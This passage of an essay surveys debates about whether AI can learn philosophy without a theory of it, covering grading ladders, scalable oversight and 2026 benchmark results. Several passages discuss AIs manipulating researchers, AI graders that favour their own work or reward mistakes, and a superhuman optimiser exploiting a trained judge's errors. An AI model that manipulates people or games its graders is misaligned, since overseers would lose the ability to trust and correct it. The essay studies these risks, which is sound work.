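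The longest reply came from a commenter who was building a company and shared Dai's interest in the subject. He thought "metaphilosophy" was hopelessly broad, because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives at it, and a category that contains everything is usually a sign of confusion. He also thought that people reason badly over long abstract chains without regular contact with reality, which is why physicists build particle accelerators. Starting a company, raising money and arguing in public had clarified more for him than reading had, including about his own values.

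Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and for examples of people who had done it successfully. The commenter answered mostly by talking about himself. Running a company shows whether a plan works, but not whether its aim was worth having, and business experience won't settle Newcomb's problem. Still, Dai has relied on this kind of feedback himself. His evidence that people overrate their own philosophical competence includes the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where some of the people involved thought they were doing the most good possible. Another commenter has blamed FTX on fraud and bad incentives instead. So real-world outcomes do sometimes reveal philosophical mistakes, though late and ambiguously.

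The same commenter thought humanity might have only a few years to avoid extinction and that metaphilosophy could wait. Dai replied that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome and that, speaking selfishly, he was a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI that was aligned in some narrow technical sense. He added that metaphilosophy seemed less likely to do harm than anything else he could work on in AI.

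In November 2025 Dai tried two other ways of getting attention. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists problems, including metaphilosophy, that he had spent years of posts trying to make visible to others. He worries that companies will hold back an AI if their leaders understand the danger, but release it if they don't. *Please Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* borrows a rule from cryptography, where amateurs learn not to trust ciphers they invented themselves. As an intern with no experience in that kind of code-breaking, Dai quickly broke a random number generator that a colleague had designed and believed in. Philosophers can rarely break each other's theories this way, because an author who is shown an ugly consequence of a theory can always accept the consequence. Anyone who does give up their own theory of ethics also has no well-tested standard theory to use instead.

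Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked Dai about some of these concerns in a podcast interview in June 2026. The questions included whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

### The Long Self-Correction

The following month, Dai (2026) argued in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that humans are not ready to build extremely powerful AI. Calls for a pause in AI development leave open what the pause is for. The "long reflection", a proposal that humanity take its time before making irreversible decisions, suggests to him that people mainly need more time to think. Dai believes instead that the problem is people themselves, and that they can't safely serve as "builders, overseers, or alignment targets".

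Dai lists eight human flaws. Humans have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. Their morality is partly a status game that discourages careful thought, and they rarely discuss how much they want power and status. They are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible philosophy. They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to fix the other flaws. They also underestimate these problems and trust partial solutions, such as an AI that accepts human correction.

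Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* proposed the long reflection, replied in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He had always meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, and could imagine it taking thousands of years. Ord would protect humanity from other catastrophes before the reflection begins, but Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because flawed people may make mistakes or declare the correction finished too soon.

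Ord also said he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. The 2013 essay has the same gap. A person can be bad at something only if there is a better way to do it, and the commenter with the company had suggested in 2023 that there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it.

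Two commenters took the question further in 2026. One compared reflection to factoring a 2,048-bit number. Suppose that after a century you have found the factors 2 and 7 and believe the rest is prime. A stranger gives you another factor, which you check and use to improve your answer, but then hypnotises you into believing that the factors are 2 and 2. Likewise, the best process of reflection you can think of may miss something crucial, and it also has to tell help from harm. The other commenter replied that a number has its factors whatever anyone does, but if values are simply whatever a person reaches by reflecting in a way they endorse, the process has nothing further to get wrong.

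If that reply is right, part of Dai's 2013 fear no longer applies, because nobody can solve a problem incorrectly when it has no correct solution. The remedy also changes from more inquiry, which helps someone who is unsure of a fact, to an eventual choice between incompatible ways of reasoning. But the hypnotist is still a threat, because hardly anyone endorses being hypnotised. A third commenter, in the 2023 thread, thought the absence of right answers would make the work more urgent. People would need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing the reasoning to machines, because the machines could not discover that for them.

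The practical dispute is about delay. A critic can grant that metaphilosophy deserves some attention and still object that a demand to solve all of it has no limit, and so could justify a very harmful pause of any length. Dai's own account strengthens the objection, because the correction ends when humans can rightly justify reshaping the universe, and the people judging that would be the ones he calls badly calibrated. Like Schmidhuber's machine, they would have no signal that they had finished.

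Dai accepts that the process may never succeed. He hopes it can because humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress over a very long time and may continue if nobody gains the power to stop them. He also called this progress a mystery in 2010, and it is still unexplained, so it is hard to say which conditions a pause would have to preserve. One commenter thought technology explained the progress, by making decent behaviour easier and more visible. If so, a pause could remove the cause of the progress it was meant to protect.

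Ord's version would sacrifice less. He would delay only radical steps such as superintelligence and settling the galaxy, keep developing narrower tools such as theorem provers, and adopt a risky technology once people had found a low-risk version. He calculates that humanity could wait for up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what the future could hold. His calculation leaves out the people alive now, who might want the cures that a superintelligence could find. Another commenter suggested that supporters of a pause will have to offer them something concrete, such as a commitment to keep using existing models to cure cancer and raise living standards while work on more advanced models is paused.

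## The case that AI can learn philosophy without a theory of it

Human philosophers learned their subject without anyone first telling them what philosophy is. They read arguments and made their own, and teachers and rivals pointed out their mistakes. If AI can learn the same way, the theory Dai wants would be useful but not necessary. Demski's learner, which takes feedback at every level, was one attempt at this kind of learning. Other writers propose methods closer to the way companies already train AI.

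### Ability and disposition

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), by Joe Carlsmith, starts from nearly the same idea as Dai. Carlsmith is a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, though he was writing in a personal capacity. He describes philosophy as a way to extend concepts to cases unlike the ones people learned them from. For example, when someone asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, they are applying moral concepts that people formed on other cases, and several ways of extending those concepts may fit the earlier cases equally well. Carlsmith suspects that often none of these ways is objectively correct, but people may still care a great deal which one an AI uses. He therefore wants AI to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that humans would endorse on reflection.

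This avoids the objection that no correct method of philosophy exists, because it requires only a method that people would accept. It doesn't specify which people. Carlsmith compares this to the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned to, and takes no strong position on either.

Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. An AI has to be able to do human-like philosophy, and it has to reason that way even when it could reason differently. He expects the capability to come by default, since a machine that is better than humans at everything will also be better at philosophy. Such a machine could predict how people would extend their ethics to an unfamiliar case, and the danger is that it wouldn't care. The capability claim is true by definition for a machine that is better at everything, but Dai is more worried about one that surpasses humans at nearly everything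 else before philosophy. Carlsmith grants that the timing could matter.

Carlsmith also thinks the task is smaller than Dai does. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. An AI that is unsure about a harder question can often ask. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster, so a mistake is only catastrophic if it sends civilisation permanently in the wrong direction. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and then use them to work on the questions that need more delicate judgement.

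Manipulation is an exception. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, yet philosophers have only a rough idea of which kinds of influence count as manipulation. An AI can't always ask people whether something is manipulative, because the situation may be too complicated to explain, there may be no time, or the AI may know that the answer depends on how it words the question. The problem also can't wait for better AIs, because the ones helping with the research could already manipulate the researchers. This comes close to the kind of unavoidable problem that Christiano challenged Dai to name in 2013, although Carlsmith asks only that the AI handle manipulation well, not that humans have a theory of it.

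Carlsmith's methods are mostly standard. Developers would collect excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, preferably by people applying a principle to a real decision rather than writing a paper. The best human judges would grade the AI's reasoning, with help from other AIs where it is too hard for them, an approach called scalable oversight. Researchers would also let AIs reflect on their own values in a contained setting and see what they concluded. Carlsmith admits that philosophy has a special disadvantage here. Forecasters can practise on short-range predictions and check the results, but nobody gets that kind of feedback in ethics.

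Dai replied in the comments, citing *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* and three of his other posts. He doubted that known methods could make up for slow, expensive human feedback that has no reliable basis. He added that human grading didn't seem safe against a superhuman optimiser, that scalable oversight had been underwhelming so far, and that an AI could look competent while missing important parts of human philosophy. Finally, he objected to the word "human-like", arguing that philosophers disagree so much that many of their conclusions and methods must be wrong. An AI that copied all their traditions would therefore copy their errors, while copying only one would impose it on everybody else.

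Dai also asked what would happen if AIs overtook humans in most fields but lagged in philosophy, by which point it might be too late to stop. He later added one narrow way out, in which the AIs might realise that they were bad at philosophy and see why that called for a pause. He expected them to lack this insight by default, but thought it might be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical competence.

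### The grading ladder

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more optimistic. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), he gives about a 60% chance that AI could in principle answer important moral questions correctly. Even if it couldn't, he thinks AIs would probably get closer to the truth than humans. He rates current models above most philosophy undergraduates and somewhat below doctoral students.

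He argues from an analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproduction and gave them philosophical ability as a by-product. He believes people can now tell, for instance, that average utilitarianism is wrong. Developers who train AI to think clearly are aiming much closer to philosophy than evolution did, so they should get better results. But he takes for granted one of the three explanations that Dai considered in 2010, that philosophical ability is a side effect of intelligence. If humans acquired it by luck, the analogy supports his conclusion much less.

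His first plan is a ladder:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether the philosophers agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers adjust the AIs to get better grades, until the AIs are somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after, and so on.

The plan works only if philosophers, and later AIs, can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. This seems true of people. Many readers can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work, though very few could have done it themselves. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the plan could still lead to more than one philosophical view. The ideal Kantian may be just as skilled as the ideal utilitarian, in which case grading for skill would never favour either.

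### Shulman's plan

The second plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising, comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI. Developers train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for reasoning. One constitution might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general theories. The developers then test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. They ask the AIs that did best the philosophical questions and trust the answers, perhaps combining several of these AIs to reduce the influence of any one AI's quirks.

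This would supply an outside reason to prefer one way of doing philosophy over another, which Dai's account of "should" lacks. But the tests can only choose between rules that lead to different checkable answers. Most people feel it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Suppose two AIs forecast equally well, but one treats this feeling as evidence and the other treats it as a bias. No forecast will show which is right. Bentham's Bulldog grants that morality may depend on having the right starting intuitions, though he hopes a superintelligence would at least be free of common human biases, such as the failure to grasp large numbers.

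### Philosophy as an ordinary science

Shulman's plan would be safer if philosophy were much like the sciences. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks it is, and *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026) works out what this would mean for AI. In his view, philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Theoretical physics, for example, might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics.

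On this view, philosophers' methods overlap with scientists', so an AI that can do science already has many of the skills philosophy requires. Philosophy also advances through small contributions from thousands of people rather than rare leaps of genius, so many copies of an AI could share the work. If AI can automate the natural and formal sciences, it should therefore be able to automate philosophy too.

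The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, and quotes Dai's 2023 remark that it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. One commenter pointed out that set theory gives an imperfect formal account of mathematics, and Solomonoff induction of science, but philosophy has nothing comparable. This is a real difference, but mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before anyone invented set theory, because they could usually agree on whether a proof worked. Another commenter thought philosophy stood out mainly because it is so easy to get stuck in a wrong answer. Contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics, and observations rarely expose mistakes.

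### Does skill on checkable questions carry over?

Recent AI proofs in mathematics count against Dai's 2019 claim, in his three-part model, that machine learning can hardly learn to propose new ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. These results are evidence about philosophy only by analogy, because philosophers have no equivalent of the checking that lets mathematicians and proof-checking programs reject bad proofs.

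The same is true of AI's record in research, though research is a closer analogy because some parts of it are easy to measure and others aren't. AI does well on the parts that a benchmark can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten measurable faults in models, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced these faults significantly and largely preserved the models' general ability. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments once someone has given them a problem. Over eight tasks, the best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

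Models do much worse when they have to judge what is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research, discuss them in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% by chance. The margin of error was about ten points, so even the best model's result may be due to chance. The model reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), newer models scored near or below chance.

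Political science shows a similar split. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness by giving models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and comparing more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches.

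Most of these tests of judgement score a model by its agreement with humans, so a model with better judgement than the experts would also lose marks. This flaw would be worse in philosophy.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) also tested models directly on judging philosophical arguments. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, they collected 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on overall quality and points such as strength and clarity. On 209 critiques that two experts rated, the second expert's scores differed from the first's by a weighted average of 0.139. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from the first expert by 0.208. Newer and larger models generally did better, which supports Carlsmith's view that the ability comes by default.

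Shulman's plan gets less support. Cooper and colleagues compared models with and without the extended "thinking" that companies train them to do before answering. The thinking helped some models slightly, hurt others slightly, and made little difference overall. Their best guess is that companies train it mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. This is weak evidence against easy transfer, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and much stronger ones have appeared since. Shulman would also compare whole ways of reasoning, rather than train one model to think for longer.

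The more recent *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses one task to test whether models understand theories of law and another to test whether they can apply them. Applying them has practical value because judges who start from the same statutes can reach different verdicts when they hold different theories. But a model could apply every theory perfectly without knowing which one is right.

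### Is judging philosophy easier than doing it?

The first step of the ladder looks feasible. Cooper and colleagues had four experts independently rate 52 critiques and then discuss their differences for seven or eight hours. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and three remained. In one case the experts largely agreed on how strong a critique was but held opposite views about its conclusion, which is what the ladder requires of its human graders. However, the experts were a small group of collaborators, and Dai's religious extremist would be a harder test. Cooper and colleagues concede that other raters might have given different results.

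The next step, in which AIs do the grading, looks riskier. One text in the dataset tries to derive an "ought" from an "is":

- "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. If that model had been grading the next generation, it would have rewarded the mistake. Dai warned in 2019 that a powerful search would find arguments that exploit a trained judge's errors, and here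 a simple objection was enough to mislead the model. Worked examples in the prompt prevented some failures like this one, but not all.

AI graders may also favour their own kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks came from Epoch's own research, so this too is only an analogy to philosophy. But a grader with the same preference there would pass its habits on to later models as if they were improvements.

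Small risks add up over many generations. Suppose each generation of AI has a 5% chance of accepting a bad habit of reasoning that no later generation notices. After ten generations, the chance that this has happened at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The 5% is invented, and later AIs might catch some errors. Human philosophers could check the early steps, but the plan matters most for the later steps, which they can no longer follow.

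Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be surprising if the ability to recognise better work suddenly stopped at some point. But a gradual decline would do the same damage and be harder to notice. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him about the plan for Forethought, doubted that AIs can evaluate their successors well enough for it to work. They also discussed the danger that people will reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre.

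### Does agreement between models show truth?

As a check, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that developers train several separate lines of AIs and trust them on the subjects where they converge. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* had suggested something similar to Dai in 2019, which was to build better and better models of philosophy and see whether they kept agreeing as they improved. The models wouldn't have to give identical answers, as long as each one's answers were acceptable and not disastrous by the others' standards. Dai replied that the models could all fail on "entire classes of philosophical problems" that nobody would know to test for.

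Suppose five judges each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is about 84%, compared with 70% for one judge. But if the judges share all their errors, the figure stays at 70%. The result could be worse still for Dai's unknown classes of problems. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right about some unfamiliar kind of question, a majority of five independent judges is right about 32% of the time, so consulting more judges makes the result less reliable.

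Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so they probably share many errors. Shulman's different constitutions would add some variety, but developers would lose part of it by keeping only the AIs that do best on the same tests. Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because if two models give incompatible answers to a question that has a correct answer, at least one is wrong and people know to be careful. Comparing models' answers is therefore more useful for detecting errors than for showing that it is safe to proceed.

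Shared human influences are less of a problem for Carlsmith. If the aim is for AI to reason as people would on reflection, then models that have all absorbed human ways of thinking have learned part of what he wants. They could still all be wrong about what people would endorse, and nobody can check their answers against those of people who have finished reflecting, because no such people exist.
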